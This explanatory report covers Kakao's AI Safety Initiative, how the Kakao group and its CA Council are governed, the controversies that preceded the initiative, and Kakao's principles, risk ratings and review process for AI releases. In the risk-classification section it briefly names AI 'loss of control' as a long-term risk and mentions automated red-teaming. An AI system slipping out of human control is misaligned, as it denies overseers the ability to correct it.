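# Kakao's AI Safety Initiative and the Oversight of AI Risk across the Kakao Group

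## What is Kakao, and how is the group run?

Kakao is a South Korean internet company best known for KakaoTalk, a messaging app that almost everyone in the country uses. It has built a group of businesses around the app, in banking, payments, taxis, music and online comics, most of them separate companies. In October 2024, Kakao announced the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI), a set of principles and procedures for reducing the risks of its AI. Kakao says the initiative covers the whole life of an AI system, from design and testing to deployment and later updates. Kakao does not itself run most of the group's businesses, so how far the rules apply depends on how the group is structured.

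### KakaoTalk and the companies around it

Kim Beom-su founded Kakao's predecessor, IWILAB, in 2006 and launched KakaoTalk in March 2010, according to the Korean news report *카카오, 둘로 나눈다* (정, 2026). In 2014 the company merged with Daum Communications, which ran one of South Korea's first web portals. It then expanded into finance, transport and entertainment.

KakaoTalk had 48.95 million monthly users in South Korea in December 2024, according to Kakao's environmental, social and governance (ESG) report (Kakao, 2025). The country has about 52 million people. Besides chatting, they use the app to send gifts, shop, receive notices from businesses and keep identity documents in a digital wallet, which has 40 million users. A faulty feature in KakaoTalk can therefore affect most of the population.

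Four affiliates, meaning legally separate companies in the group, come up again and again in discussions of Kakao's AI:

- KakaoBank, an internet-only bank listed on the stock exchange;
- Kakao Pay, a listed payments company with its own securities and insurance subsidiaries;
- Kakao Mobility, which runs Kakao T, an app for taxis, hired drivers, parking, trains and flights;
- Kakao Entertainment, which produces music, video and online comics and runs the music service Melon.

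The group has shrunk by about a third in a little over two years. It had 142 affiliates in September 2023 and 132 in March 2024, when Shina Chung became Kakao's chief executive. By October 2025 it had 99, and Chung told shareholders that the number would fall to around 80 by the end of the year, according to a summary of her letter in Kakao (2025). But Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, put the year-end figure at 94 and expected 88 once Kakao had sold its stake in its games company. The group still includes the bank, the payments company and the taxi business.

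### What the parent can order

Kakao, the parent company, had 4,028 employees at the end of 2024. It runs KakaoTalk and has also handled investment and general management for the group. Its managers have ordinary authority over its own staff and services, so the chief executive can, for example, hold back a new KakaoTalk feature. The managers answer to a six-member board of two executives and four outside directors, as Kakao (2026) reported after its annual shareholders' meeting in March.

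Kakao is a shareholder in its affiliates. It can vote on who sits on an affiliate's board, and if its stake is large enough, it can in effect choose the directors. It cannot give instructions to the affiliate's engineers. The affiliate's own chief executive and board decide whether to release a product, and their legal duties are to the affiliate.

Korean law recently expanded directors' duty of loyalty, which they now owe to shareholders as well as to the company. *2025 결산, 감사위원회 체크포인트*, a checklist for audit committees from the accounting firm Samil PwC, lists the wider duty among the amendments already made to the Commercial Act. Kakao Pay is a listed affiliate, so outside investors hold some of its shares. A director there who delays a profitable AI service at the parent's request needs to justify the delay in terms of Kakao Pay's own interests, and the group's preference may not be enough.

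Financial firms must also follow rules that Deloitte (2024) summarised in a newsletter on corporate governance. Each firm must file a chart that assigns responsibilities to its executives, with banks and financial holding companies in the first wave. Once the chart is filed, the executives have a personal duty to manage internal control in their own areas. The chief executive must look for risks that could lead to breaches of the law or of internal standards, and stop similar breaches from recurring. KakaoBank's chief executive is therefore responsible for the bank's controls regardless of what Kakao has decided about AI. A group policy can add to the bank's obligations but does not excuse it from meeting them.

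The separation extends to routine reporting. KakaoBank publishes its own sustainability report, and the edition covering 2022, 카카오뱅크 (2023), went to the ESG committee of the bank's board before publication. Kakao's board also has an ESG committee, which Kakao calls its highest decision-making body on sustainability. Both board committees are separate from the similarly named ESG Committee of the CA Council, the group's coordinating body.

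Kakao can still set common rules, but it mostly has to do so by agreement. The wording on its sustainability pages reflects this, describing a common direction to "coordinate and enhance" work across subsidiaries.

### The CA Council

That agreement is supposed to form in the Corporate Alignment Council, or CA Council. The council grew out of a centre that Kakao set up in 2017 to help headquarters and affiliates work together. According to Asia Economy's *In the End, Kim Beom-su Steps In Personally*, the centre at first mostly worked on profit models for the affiliates and helped them attract investment, and Kim wanted at the time to raise a hundred chief executives and give them a lot of freedom. In January 2022, after a controversy over share sales by affiliate executives, Kakao renamed the centre the Corporate Alignment Center and put Yeo Min-su, of Kakao's own top management, in charge.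 In *Kakao Strengthens 'Control Tower' Overseeing Subsidiaries*, Kang reported criticism that no organisation had been managing the group as a whole.

The larger change came two years later, on 2 January 2024, when Kim and Chung, then about to become chief executive, took over as co-chairs of a rebuilt Council. It had thirteen members, about a tenth of the companies in the group. They were Kakao itself and twelve affiliates, including the bank, the payments company, the taxi company and Kakao Brain, then the group's AI research company. Kakao (2024) announced that the members' chief executives had to sit on a committee for management reform, could join up to three other committees, and would meet every month from February. Chung spoke of leaving behind a "loose and autonomous management style". Asia Economy's *Kakao's Kim Beom-su Leads Group Management* compared the new body to Samsung's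 former Future Strategy Office, the central staff that once steered Samsung's affiliates.

In February 2024 the Council settled on five committees. Kim chaired management reform, and Chung chaired strategy, which reviewed investments and the affiliates' performance targets. Lee Na-ri, a former communications executive at the online grocer Kurly, led brand communication. Kwon Dae-yeol chaired the ESG Committee and, temporarily, a fifth committee for audit, ethics and legal matters. The group's Technology Ethics Subcommittee, which sets common AI policies, began work under the ESG Committee that April.

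Kakao describes the Council's decisions as advice to the affiliates. Each committee gives its views on direction and policy, and its chair then decides on "recommendations and advisory opinions" for the member companies (Kakao, 2024). Asia Economy's *Kakao CA Council Forms 5 Committees...Strengthening Affiliate Control* calls the Council a control tower, but it describes the same advisory opinions and refers to the members as companies "under agreement", which suggests that the Council's authority rests on their consent.

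One firmer requirement applied to deals. Before a member company made a final decision on a new investment, fundraising, a sale of shares or a change in governance, it had to go through a risk review by the Council's committees and then report to the Compliance and Trust Committee, an outside body that monitors legal compliance in the group. The February 2024 rule did not require an affiliate to bring a new AI product to the Council.

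The Council's advice can still influence the affiliates because the Council was also to support the appointment of senior executives across the group, including the affiliates' chief executives. Its strategy committee also looked at their performance targets. A chief executive who was appointed partly because of the Council's support will probably hesitate to ignore its recommendations. Outsiders can't easily tell how often chief executives have ignored them, since nearly all descriptions of the Council come from Kakao or from articles based on its announcements.

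As of late 2026, the Council is smaller than it was. Chung, who was chairing it alone by January 2026, announced a reorganisation that month, which took effect on 1 February. Kakao's *Reforming the CA Consultative Body Structure* (2026) describes how three offices, for investment, finance and personnel, and four individual leads, for ESG, public relations, public affairs and compliance, replaced the four remaining committees, two divisions and one unit. The ESG Committee no longer exists, but Kwon kept the ESG brief as one of the leads. The staff who had worked on the four leads' subjects moved into Kakao itself, so the people who coordinate ESG and compliance across the group now work inside the parent company. Kakao's stated reasons for the change were speed and growth, not AI oversight.

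The Council's membership has also shrunk. Digital Today expected it to fall to five companies after the sale of the games business: Kakao, KakaoBank, Kakao Mobility, Kakao Pay and Kakao Entertainment. The same five took part in the Compliance and Trust Committee's workshop in June, according to Digital Today (2026). Kakao's website now describes the Council as the group's "highest consultative body", which fairly summarizes its formal powers. The arrangement may soon change, as Kakao plans to split into two companies on 1 January 2027 if shareholders agree.

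### The AI that the group builds and uses

Kakao develops its own AI models under the name Kanana. Many are small by the standards of the leading American laboratories, and Kakao has released several for anyone to download. The smallest, Kanana Nano, is light enough to run on a phone. Kakao chose it for Kanana in KakaoTalk, an assistant that follows a conversation and offers information before the user asks for it (유, 2026, *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다*). Running the model on the phone helps protect privacy because the assistant can work without sending the conversation to a server.

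That approach has limits. Kakao now plans to keep simple requests on the phone and send harder ones to larger models, according to 정 (2026), in *15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장*, a report from the company's developer conference in October 2026. Kakao also relies on OpenAI's model. ChatGPT for Kakao puts OpenAI's chatbot inside KakaoTalk's chat tab, and about 13 million people had signed up by the end of June 2026. Kakao can decide what surrounds the model, such as which shops and services connect to it, but OpenAI trains it.

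In October 2026, Kakao closed its standalone Kanana app, about 17 months after the first test version, and turned to assistants inside KakaoTalk (Lee, 2026, *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition*). The main one is Kanana Space, which entered a closed test in December. Users swipe the screen with two fingers and ask, by voice or text, for help with messages, schedules or web searches. Kakao plans to add shopping, reservations and money transfers. A companion tool called Kanvas will let people assemble teams of AI agents on their own computers. These agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

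An AI assistant that acts can do more damage than one that only answers, and Kakao has announced some limits. Lee (2026) reported in *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface* that Kim Dae-nyeon, Kakao's head of design, said users must give final approval before Kanana Space sends a message or makes a payment. Kanvas gives each agent a separate browser so that one agent cannot use another's logins. Song Jae-ha, the chief technology officer, promised further controls to keep agents within what the user has agreed to. He also said that an assistant should not conclude that someone likes children's shoes because they bought a pair for a nephew or niece. To avoid such errors, Kakao's planned memory system would store facts separately from interpretations, as 정 (2026) reported in *카카오 "AI로 다음 10년도 연결"*. Kakao made these statements about its designs at a conference two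 months before the first outside users tried Kanana Space.

The affiliates also run their own AI, much of which customers never see. Kakao Mobility's dispatch software decides which driver receives a taxi call. KakaoBank and Kakao Pay use automated systems to detect suspected fraud. Kakao Pay also has a company-wide AI programme, which it presents in an ESG report separate from Kakao's (Kang, 2026, *'Financial Innovation Through the Shift to AX'... kakaopay Publishes ESG Report*). The harms differ greatly between systems. A biased dispatch system costs drivers income and an overcautious fraud filter can lock people out of their own money, both of which a checklist written for chatbots would miss.

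### Risk management, compliance and AI safety

Kakao deals with such problems under three headings that are easy to confuse. Enterprise risk management means identifying, ranking and handling everything that could seriously harm a company or the people it affects. Compliance means making sure the company and its staff obey the law and the company's own rules. AI safety, as Kakao uses the term, means reducing the risks of developing and deploying AI systems.

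Suppose Kanana Space can already transfer money, and a user asks it to pay a friend back for dinner. It picks the wrong friend from the chat, and the user taps "approve" without looking closely. The AI safety team would ask how often the model makes this mistake, whether a stranger could deliberately cause it by sending a message, and whether the approval screen shows the recipient clearly enough. A compliance officer would ask whether Kakao had permission to process the chat and whether the transfer followed the rules on electronic payments. The money could still go to the wrong person even if Kakao met both requirements. Enterprise risk management would compare the problem with others, such as a data-centre failure or a leak of personal data, and decide who is responsible for it and how much effort it deserves.

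In its ESG report for 2024, Kakao assessed 24 issues by their effect on society and on its finances. User protection, privacy and security, and climate change scored high on both, and Kakao added risk management as a fourth priority because the board regularly reviews it. Technology ethics was one of the 24 issues but not one of the four priorities, though some of the harm that AI could do to users would fall under user protection.

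## Which governance crises came before the initiative?

Between 2021 and 2024, Kakao and its affiliates faced a series of controversies: a share sale by executives, a five-day outage, two privacy cases, a contested takeover and several disputes over taxis. They ended very differently. Regulators imposed fines in several of them, a court cancelled one of the largest fines, and Kakao's founder won a final acquittal in November 2026.

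### Fast growth and a share sale

The number of Kakao affiliates in South Korea grew from about 45 in 2015 to 118 in 2021. Some moved into trades that small firms relied on, such as flower delivery, hair-salon bookings and hired drivers. In August 2021, Kakao Mobility raised the fee for a faster taxi call to as much as 5,000 won (about four US dollars), but backed down after protests. In September, Kakao promised to leave some of these trades and to spend 300 billion won over five years on the small businesses and workers who depended on its platforms. Founder Kim Beom-su apologised to lawmakers in October.

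The complaint was political, and no court ruled the expansion as a whole unlawful. But the affiliates had a great deal of freedom, and nobody at the centre seems to have considered how their combined expansion would look to a florist or a taxi driver.

Kakao Pay listed on the stock exchange on 3 November 2021. On 10 December its chief executive, Ryu Young-joon, and seven other executives sold about 440,000 shares for roughly 90 billion won. They had obtained the shares cheaply through stock options. The share price fell, and employees who had bought stock through the company's scheme could not sell theirs for a year.

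The sale was legal. Korean rules stopped certain insiders from selling for six months after a listing, but did not cover shares that executives obtained by exercising options after the listing. Regulators closed that gap in 2022. Kakao also had no rule against such sales. It had just chosen Ryu as its next co-chief executive, but Ryu gave up the post in January 2022 after staff protested. Kakao then barred executives of newly listed affiliates from selling shares for a year, and their chief executives for two.

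### The outage of October 2022

On the afternoon of 15 October 2022, a fire broke out in a battery room at a data centre owned by the IT company SK C&C in Pangyo, south of Seoul, and about 32,000 of Kakao's servers lost power. The messaging app KakaoTalk stopped working, as did Kakao's taxi-hailing, payment and email services and logins to other companies' websites that relied on a Kakao account. Taxi drivers lost fares and small shops lost orders. Kakao took 127.5 hours to restore everything.

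Kakao was responsible for how long the outage lasted, though it did not cause the fire. Government investigators reported in December that Kakao had standby servers elsewhere, but that the tools staff needed to switch to them were also in Pangyo. Central functions such as checking users' logins were there too. Naver, Kakao's main rival, had servers in the same building and restored most of its services within hours.

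Namkoong Whon, one of Kakao's two chief executives, resigned four days after the fire. Kakao offered compensation to users and small businesses. The government ordered it to improve its backups, and the National Assembly extended disaster-planning duties to large online services. Kakao formed its enterprise risk management committee (ERM Committee) that December.

### The SM Entertainment case

In February 2023, Kakao was competing with Hybe, the company behind the band BTS, for control of the K-pop agency SM Entertainment. Hybe had offered SM's shareholders 120,000 won a share. Such offers tend to fail if the market price rises above them, because shareholders can get more by selling on the exchange. According to *'SM 시세조종' 김범수 무죄 확정…공소청 '상고 포기'* (최, 2026), prosecutors alleged that Kakao's side manipulated the price on four days that month to keep it above 120,000 won. On the last of those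 days, Kakao and Kakao Entertainment bought 4.9% of SM. If the charge had been true, the victims would have been Hybe and the investors who traded at a manipulated price.

Kim was detained on 23 July 2024, and prosecutors indicted him on 8 August. He later obtained bail, which the Seoul High Court refused to revoke (The Asia Business Daily, *Court Rejects Prosecutors' Appeal to Cancel Kakao's Kim Beom-su's Bail*). Prosecutors sought 15 years in prison for Kim and seven to twelve years for three former executives, including former Kakao chief executive Hong Eun-taek. If Kakao itself had been convicted, it could also have lost control of KakaoBank, because the law limits how much of an internet-only bank a company may own if it has recently been fined for a financial offence.

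The Seoul Southern District Court acquitted Kim, his former colleagues and both companies on 21 October 2025. It found too little evidence that Kakao's managers had planned to block Hybe's offer or agreed to manipulate the price. It also questioned whether Kakao had needed SM. The main witness to the alleged collusion with a private-equity firm was Lee Jun-ho, a former investment executive at Kakao Entertainment. The judges rejected his testimony as inconsistent and at odds with the objective circumstances. They noted that he had changed it to fit the charges while under pressure from a separate investigation and repeated requests for his arrest.

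Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the court had misjudged recorded phone calls and other evidence. At the final appeal hearing, Kim said he had opposed an open bidding contest and had advised his colleagues to negotiate with Hybe, according to *항소심서도 '징역 15년 구형' 김범수 "불법 지시한 적 없어" 호소⋯11월 20일 선고* (정, 2026). The High Court upheld the acquittals on 20 November 2026. It held that buying shares in a takeover fight is not a crime merely because the purchases move the price, and it saw no sign of artificial trading in Kakao's orders.

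A week later, prosecutors decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, which made the verdict final (The Korea Times, *Kakao founder's acquittal finalized as prosecutors decide not to appeal*, 2026). The courts found no crime, so the case doesn't prove that Kakao's controls failed. It still disrupted the group. Kim spent about three months in detention and stepped down as chair of the CA Council in March 2025, during the trial.

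### The taxi dispatch case

The dispatch case began in 2020, when taxi organisations told the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the competition authority, that Kakao Mobility was steering passengers to its own franchise. The KFTC sent the company a formal statement of its case in April 2022, as Lee reported in *Fair Trade Commission Begins Sanctions on 'Call Steering'*.

Passengers can order two main kinds of taxi on Kakao T. A "general call" has no booking fee and can go to any taxi driver who uses the app. Kakao T Blue, a franchise that Kakao Mobility launched in March 2019, charges a fee of up to 3,000 won a ride and uses only its own drivers. But Blue drivers can also take general calls, so they compete with independent drivers for those passengers. Kakao Mobility's software assigns the calls, and the company also earns money from the franchise.

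According to Lee, in *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility*, Kakao Mobility's software at first mainly looked for the driver who could reach the passenger soonest. In April 2020, the company added the driver's acceptance rate, the share of offered rides the driver had taken, as a criterion. Drivers above a threshold of 40% or 50% then had priority for the first offer.

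Suppose a passenger makes a general call. An independent driver with an acceptance rate of 30% is two minutes away, and a Blue driver with a rate of 90% is five minutes away. The independent driver would normally have got the call under the earlier rule, but the Blue driver gets the first offer under the new one.

The rule did not mention the franchise, but the two groups of drivers earned their acceptance rates in different ways. Blue drivers had to take the rides the system assigned them, because the franchise promised passengers that no driver would refuse them. Independent drivers saw the destination and had five seconds to decide. Their rate fell each time they turned down a poor fare or missed an offer because they were using another app. The KFTC argued that the rate was therefore a proxy for franchise membership.

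The authority also objected to how the software treated Blue drivers before April 2020 and how it handled short trips. In the OECD's *Monopolisation, Moat Building and Entrenchment Strategies* (2024), the authority says the software began favouring Blue drivers when the franchise launched in March 2019, and gave unprofitable trips of under a kilometre to independent drivers instead of Blue drivers.

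The KFTC's evidence of intent came from inside the company. According to the KFTC, Kakao Mobility tested the 2020 rule for unequal effects, found that about 73% of dispatches would go to franchise drivers, and introduced it anyway. The KFTC also said that employees had written in work chats that it would catch them if the priority for franchise drivers became known, and that the company had not told drivers about the change, although it affected their income.

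According to the KFTC, Blue drivers took 35 to 321 more rides a month than other drivers between May 2019 and July 2021. They earned 1.04 to 2.21 times as much. This gave drivers a reason to join, and Blue's share of all franchise taxis rose from 14.2% in 2019 to 73.7% in 2021. The KFTC said this weakened rival franchises and could eventually raise fees for passengers and drivers.

These gaps don't isolate the algorithm's effect, because Blue drivers could not refuse rides and would probably have completed more of them under almost any dispatch rule. The wide range also suggests that the advantage varied a lot from month to month.

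Kakao Mobility defended using the acceptance rate as a way to find a willing driver quickly. If the nearest driver declines a ride, the passenger has to wait while the software tries the next one. The company said that after the change, the share of successful dispatches rose by 9 percentage points and the average wait for a driver to accept fell by 43%. It attributed the independent drivers' lower acceptance rates to their own choices, including not joining the franchise.

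The KFTC replied that the software was now sending taxis from farther away, so passengers waited longer for the car to arrive. The two sides were measuring different parts of the wait. Passengers care about the total, and whether a 43% cut in the first part outweighs a longer drive depends on how many minutes each part takes.

On 14 February 2023, the KFTC announced a fine of 25.7 billion won for Kakao Mobility, about twice the company's operating profit in 2021, its first profitable year. The authority ordered the company to remove the discriminatory elements from the algorithm and report back within 60 days. The company could still use acceptance rates, but it had to calculate them in a way that did not disadvantage either group. The fine had grown to 27.1 billion won by July, when the company sued to overturn it and asked the court to suspend the order, according to The Asia Business Daily's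 *'271 Billion Won Fine' Kakao Mobility Files Administrative Lawsuit*.

The Seoul High Court cancelled both the fine and the order on 22 May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. Kim & Chang, the law firm that represented the company, wrote on IFLR1000 that the court had to decide whether the algorithm abused a dominant position and whether it was an unfair trade practice. Both questions depended largely on whether Kakao Mobility had discriminated between the two groups of drivers. The court found it difficult to conclude that the company had, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers.

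The KFTC appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case was still pending at the end of November 2026, as 조 (2026) reported in *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫*. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case, concluding on 26 January 2026 that the dispatch system did not violate competition law, according to Korea Bizwire's *Kakao Mobility Seeks Comeback With Autonomous Driving and Robotics*.

Two recent Supreme Court judgments on Naver may worry the KFTC. The KFTC had accused Naver of adjusting its shopping search to favour its own marketplace, and its OECD note *Algorithmic competition* (2023) presented that case as a forerunner of the one against Kakao Mobility. The Seoul High Court sided with the KFTC, but in October 2025 the Supreme Court (대법원) overturned that ruling and sent the case back in *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025). Three weeks later it also ruled against the KFTC over Naver's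 video search in *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025). Search rankings and taxi dispatch work differently, so neither judgment decides the Kakao Mobility case. But they suggest that the KFTC must do more than show that an algorithm benefits the company's own business.

As things stand, Kakao Mobility has not broken competition law with its dispatch system. That does not settle whether the system was fair to drivers, because a company can comply with competition law and still keep people uninformed about a score that affects their pay.

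### Blocked calls and overstated revenue

In a case separate from the dispatch case but involving the same app, prosecutors allege that Kakao Mobility cut rival franchises off from general calls. They say that between February 2021 and December 2023 it demanded fees or business secrets, such as ride starting points and routes, from four smaller franchise operators, and blocked the drivers of those that refused. MLex's *Kakao Mobility indicted in South Korea over alleged taxi call-blocking scheme* (2026) summarises the charges, including the claim that drivers lost income and that some of the smaller competitors suspended their franchise business.

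The KFTC announced a fine of 72.4 billion won for this conduct in October 2024, then cut it to 15.1 billion in December because of a third dispute, over Kakao Mobility's accounts. The company collected about 20% of franchise taxis' fares as a fee and paid most of it back under separate contracts for data and advertising. It had counted the whole fee as revenue, but financial regulators decided that it should have counted only the part it kept. That decision reduced the fine because the KFTC had based it on revenue.

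Kakao Mobility had been hoping to list on the stock exchange, so inflated revenue could have misled investors. On 6 November 2024, the regulators found gross negligence but no intent. They fined the company 3.46 billion won and its chief executive, Ryu Geung-seon, 340 million won, and passed the case to prosecutors. Kakao Mobility planned to accept the decision, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility Faces Severe Sanctions for 'Revenue Inflation'*.

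In January 2026, prosecutors cleared the company of breaking accounting standards and, on the same day, announced charges against Kakao Mobility, Ryu and two other executives over the blocked calls. At a hearing in June, the defence argued that the law cannot force even a monopolist to share the source of its competitive strength, according to 이데일리's *'콜 차단 의혹' 카카오모빌리티 "거래상 지위 남용 조건 충족 안 해* (2026). The company's separate challenge to the KFTC's sanctions was pending at the Seoul High Court in late November. The blocking therefore remains an allegation in the criminal case, and the company still disputes the KFTC's finding.

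### Personal data

KakaoTalk's open chats let strangers talk about a shared interest, such as investing, without revealing who they are. In March 2023, reports emerged that someone was selling the personal details of people in these chats.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, later described how the attack worked. Kakao gave each participant a temporary ID, but in older rooms it had built that ID from the user's permanent member number without encryption, so the attackers could work out the member number. They also ran phone numbers in bulk through KakaoTalk's feature for adding friends, which let them link member numbers to names and phone numbers. By matching the member numbers from both sources, they could identify people in a supposedly anonymous room.

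The commission found that the attackers had looked up at least 65,719 records. In May 2024, it fined Kakao 15.1 billion won, then the largest privacy fine on a Korean company. It faulted Kakao for the weak IDs and for failing to report the leak and notify the people affected. Kakao went to court, arguing that member numbers and temporary IDs do not identify anyone by themselves and that the hackers had obtained the other details illegally. Neither number identifies anyone alone, but the attack worked because Kakao's own features made them easy to combine.

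In the Kakao Pay case, the company itself sent data on about 40 million people to Alipay, a Chinese payments company. Alipay used the data to calculate a score for Apple that estimated how likely customers were to have enough money in their accounts when Apple charged them for purchases. The data covered many people who had never used Kakao Pay with Apple and some who did not own an Apple device.

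Kakao Pay maintained that it had only outsourced data processing, which does not require users' consent. The privacy commission disagreed and fined it 5.97 billion won in January 2025. It objected that Kakao Pay had sent the data without consent, and that a service for some customers did not justify sending everyone's details abroad. The commission also ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model it had built with the data. The decision came three months after Kakao announced Kakao ASI, but the transfers had begun in 2018.

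### Four kinds of failure

Most of these events fit under one of four headings, though a heading says nothing about guilt.

| Kind of failure | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive conduct | Kakao Pay share sales, 2021 | Legal, but the incoming co-chief executive withdrew |
| Executive conduct (alleged) | SM Entertainment share purchases, 2023 | Final acquittal in November 2026 |
| Service resilience | KakaoTalk outage, 2022 | Government ordered better backups |
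| Data protection | Open-chat leak, 2023 | Fine of 15.1 billion won, which Kakao challenged |
| Data protection | Kakao Pay's transfers to Alipay, from 2018 | Fine of 5.97 billion won |
| Algorithmic fairness (alleged) | Taxi dispatch, from 2019 | Fine cancelled in 2025, Supreme Court appeal pending |

The other events were less clearly about executive conduct. The 2021 expansion was a failure of group strategy, and the accounting dispute was about financial reporting. The call-blocking case comes closest, because prosecutors accuse managers of deciding to shut out rivals. Software may have carried out the blocking, but this did not require an algorithm to compare drivers.

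The regulator's main objections to the Alipay transfers would have applied even if Alipay had not used the data for automated scoring, though the transfers could also count as an AI problem because the data went into an automated score about people's finances. The dispatch case was the only one in which the dispute was about how an automated system ranked people, and the KFTC has so far failed to defend its finding in court.

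## What does the AI Safety Initiative require, and who approves a release?

Kakao presented Kakao ASI at its developer conference on 23 October 2024, the same month that the KFTC announced its fine over blocked taxi calls. The initiative consists of a list of ethical principles, a cycle for finding and reducing risks, and a decision-making chain that ends with the chief executive. According to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI*, the initiative covers harm from human negligence or mistakes as well as harm from the AI itself.

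Kakao wrote the initiative, which it calls a comprehensive guideline. Its own staff apply it, and its management can change it. Outsiders know the rules mainly from two Kakao publications, a technology ethics report from December 2024 and an ESG report from June 2025. Some details may have changed since then. Lee (2026) reported in *Kakao Publishes Sustainability Report* that Kakao published a newer sustainability report on 24 June 2026, with AI safety among its highlights.

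### The ten principles

Kakao has had written principles for its algorithms since January 2018. It later added clauses on inclusion, children and teenagers, and privacy, according to a company press release (Kakao, 2024). In March 2023, Kakao replaced the algorithm charter with nine principles for responsible AI, and it added a tenth in late 2024.

Kakao's *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), the technology ethics report, arranges the ten in three tiers:

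- **Universal principle.** Social ethics: Kakao will keep its AI work within society's ethics and pursue human benefit and happiness.
- **Upper tier.** Inclusiveness: everyone should be able to use the group's AI equally, whatever their age or disability. Human rights: Kakao will respect them throughout development and use, and prepare for cases where AI puts them at risk.
- **Middle tier.** This has seven principles: non-discrimination and non-bias; transparency; security, safety and independence; privacy; user protection; vigilance against unintended social effects; and user autonomy.

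The top tier gives a general direction. Kakao links the upper tier to changes in technology and society, and the middle tier to detailed cases and practical steps. It has not explained what staff should do when two principles conflict. For example, a company that explains in detail how its fraud filter works is more transparent, but it also helps fraudsters get past the filter. Transparency and security are both in the middle tier, so the tiers would not determine which principle takes priority.

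Most of the principles commit Kakao to "strive" for something or guard against something, which makes them hard to breach. The transparency principle also has an exception. In the English wording of Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, the company promises to explain its AI to users "to the extent that it does not impair corporate competitiveness". This exception could protect legitimate trade secrets, but a company could also cite it to justify hiding a new dispatch rule from the drivers it affects. The KFTC accused Kakao Mobility of hiding such a rule.

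In the tenth principle, Kakao says it will try to prevent users from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their autonomy, and to prevent uses that threaten their physical, mental or social safety. Its English texts call the principle "user autonomy", "user agency" or "user subjectivity". The technology ethics report dates its addition to October 2024 in one place and November in another. Kakao presented the principle at a United Nations forum on business and human rights in Geneva on 25 November.

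Kakao said it made the change because flawed technology and users' overdependence had together put lives at risk in some cases. It worked on the clause with the Korean Society of AI Ethics. Byeon Sun-yong, an ethicist who helped write the clause, called it a response to overdependence and obsession in AI services.

The other principles mostly deal with systems that malfunction, leak data or treat people unfairly, but the tenth can apply to a system that works as intended and that its users love. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day may rate it highly. The principle can also conflict with business goals, because companies usually want people to use their services more. Kakao has not said what level of dependence it considers excessive.

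### How Kakao finds and rates risks

The second part of Kakao ASI is a cycle in which staff identify risks, assess how serious they are and respond by trying to reduce them. Staff are supposed to repeat this cycle throughout the system's life.

To identify risks, Kakao sorts them by whether the AI or a human causes them. It calls risks caused by the AI "technical" and those caused by humans "ethical", and divides each group into two categories, as it explained in its ESG report.

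| Cause | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Flawed output | The system gives wrong or incomplete results. Kakao treats this as a short-term risk. |
| AI | Loss of control | The system becomes more advanced and behaves in ways nobody predicted. Kakao treats this as a long-term risk. |
| Human | Deliberate abuse | Someone intentionally uses the system for an unethical purpose. |
| Human | Carelessness | Someone causes harm without meaning to, for example through poor management. |

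The division is meant to match each risk with a suitable test and remedy. Kakao can retrain a model that makes up facts, but retraining won't help much if employees paste customers' data into a model. In that case, Kakao needs to change what employees can do.

Many problems have both causes. Suppose an assistant misunderstands people who speak a regional dialect because its developers collected too little speech from that region. The output is flawed, and the developers were careless. Kakao could file the problem under either heading, and fixing it would probably require both better data and a new rule for collecting it.

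A harder case is a system that does what the company wants but harms someone else. Suppose a reviewer at Kakao came across a plan like the one the KFTC alleged in the taxi dispatch case. The software would be working correctly, so the plan would not count as flawed output, or as carelessness if managers knew the effect. The reviewer would have to list it as deliberate abuse, which would mean telling colleagues that their business plan was unethical.

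Kakao assesses risks using safety benchmarks and automated red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In Kakao's automated version, a program generates many of the attacks. Kakao then rates the risk as low, medium or high.

If the rating is high, the developers must respond, for instance by retraining the model or adding controls such as a guardrail model, which screens what users type and what the AI answers. Kakao then tests the system again and can release it once the rating is medium or lower.

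This is the clearest condition for a release in Kakao ASI, but Kakao has not published the criteria that separate medium risk from high. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 20 of 1,000 test messages about self-harm. That 2% failure rate might look like a medium risk, but if users sent a million such messages a year, it would mean about 20,000 dangerous answers. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether Kakao considers only the rate or also how many people a failure could reach.

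### The AI Safety unit and the AI Guardians

The third part of Kakao ASI, governance, has three levels: the AI Safety unit, the ERM Committee and top management.

Kakao created the AI Safety unit in April 2024. The unit took over from an AI policy task force set up in April 2023. It runs the risk cycle, passes on the results and updates Kakao ASI when it finds new kinds of risk. In 2024 it had two task forces. One built guardrail models, and the other, the AI Guardians, worked with staff from other departments to review AI models and services.

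The AI Guardians' review has four steps:

1. The team that is building the service asks for a review.
2. The AI Safety unit sends back the reviewers' comments and the results of its safety tests.
3. The team makes the improvements.
4. The unit gives its final opinion to management.

Staff from the legal, security, privacy, external affairs, and public relations and branding departments take part. Their involvement makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem outside the engineers' expertise. For example, a privacy specialist may ask why a service needs to store a conversation at all, when an engineer may only check that the storage is secure.

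The benefit of including public relations staff is less clear. They may know better than engineers what users would find creepy or insulting, but they may also focus on problems that could embarrass Kakao. Kakao has not explained how the AI Guardians settle disagreements, or whether a single department can stop a release.

Kakao requires a review both for AI tools that only employees use and for services it offers to the public. Teams can prepare with a guideline for generative AI, which includes questions on security and privacy for the design stage. They then apply for a review, explain the service at a meeting and make changes, if necessary over several rounds. For an internal tool, the process ends there. A public service also needs a completed core checklist and the ERM Committee's approval.

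### The ERM Committee and the final decision

The ERM Committee, created in December 2022, reports directly to the chief executive. Technology ethics is one of the 14 risk categories it covers, which also include privacy, reputation, climate change and exchange rates.

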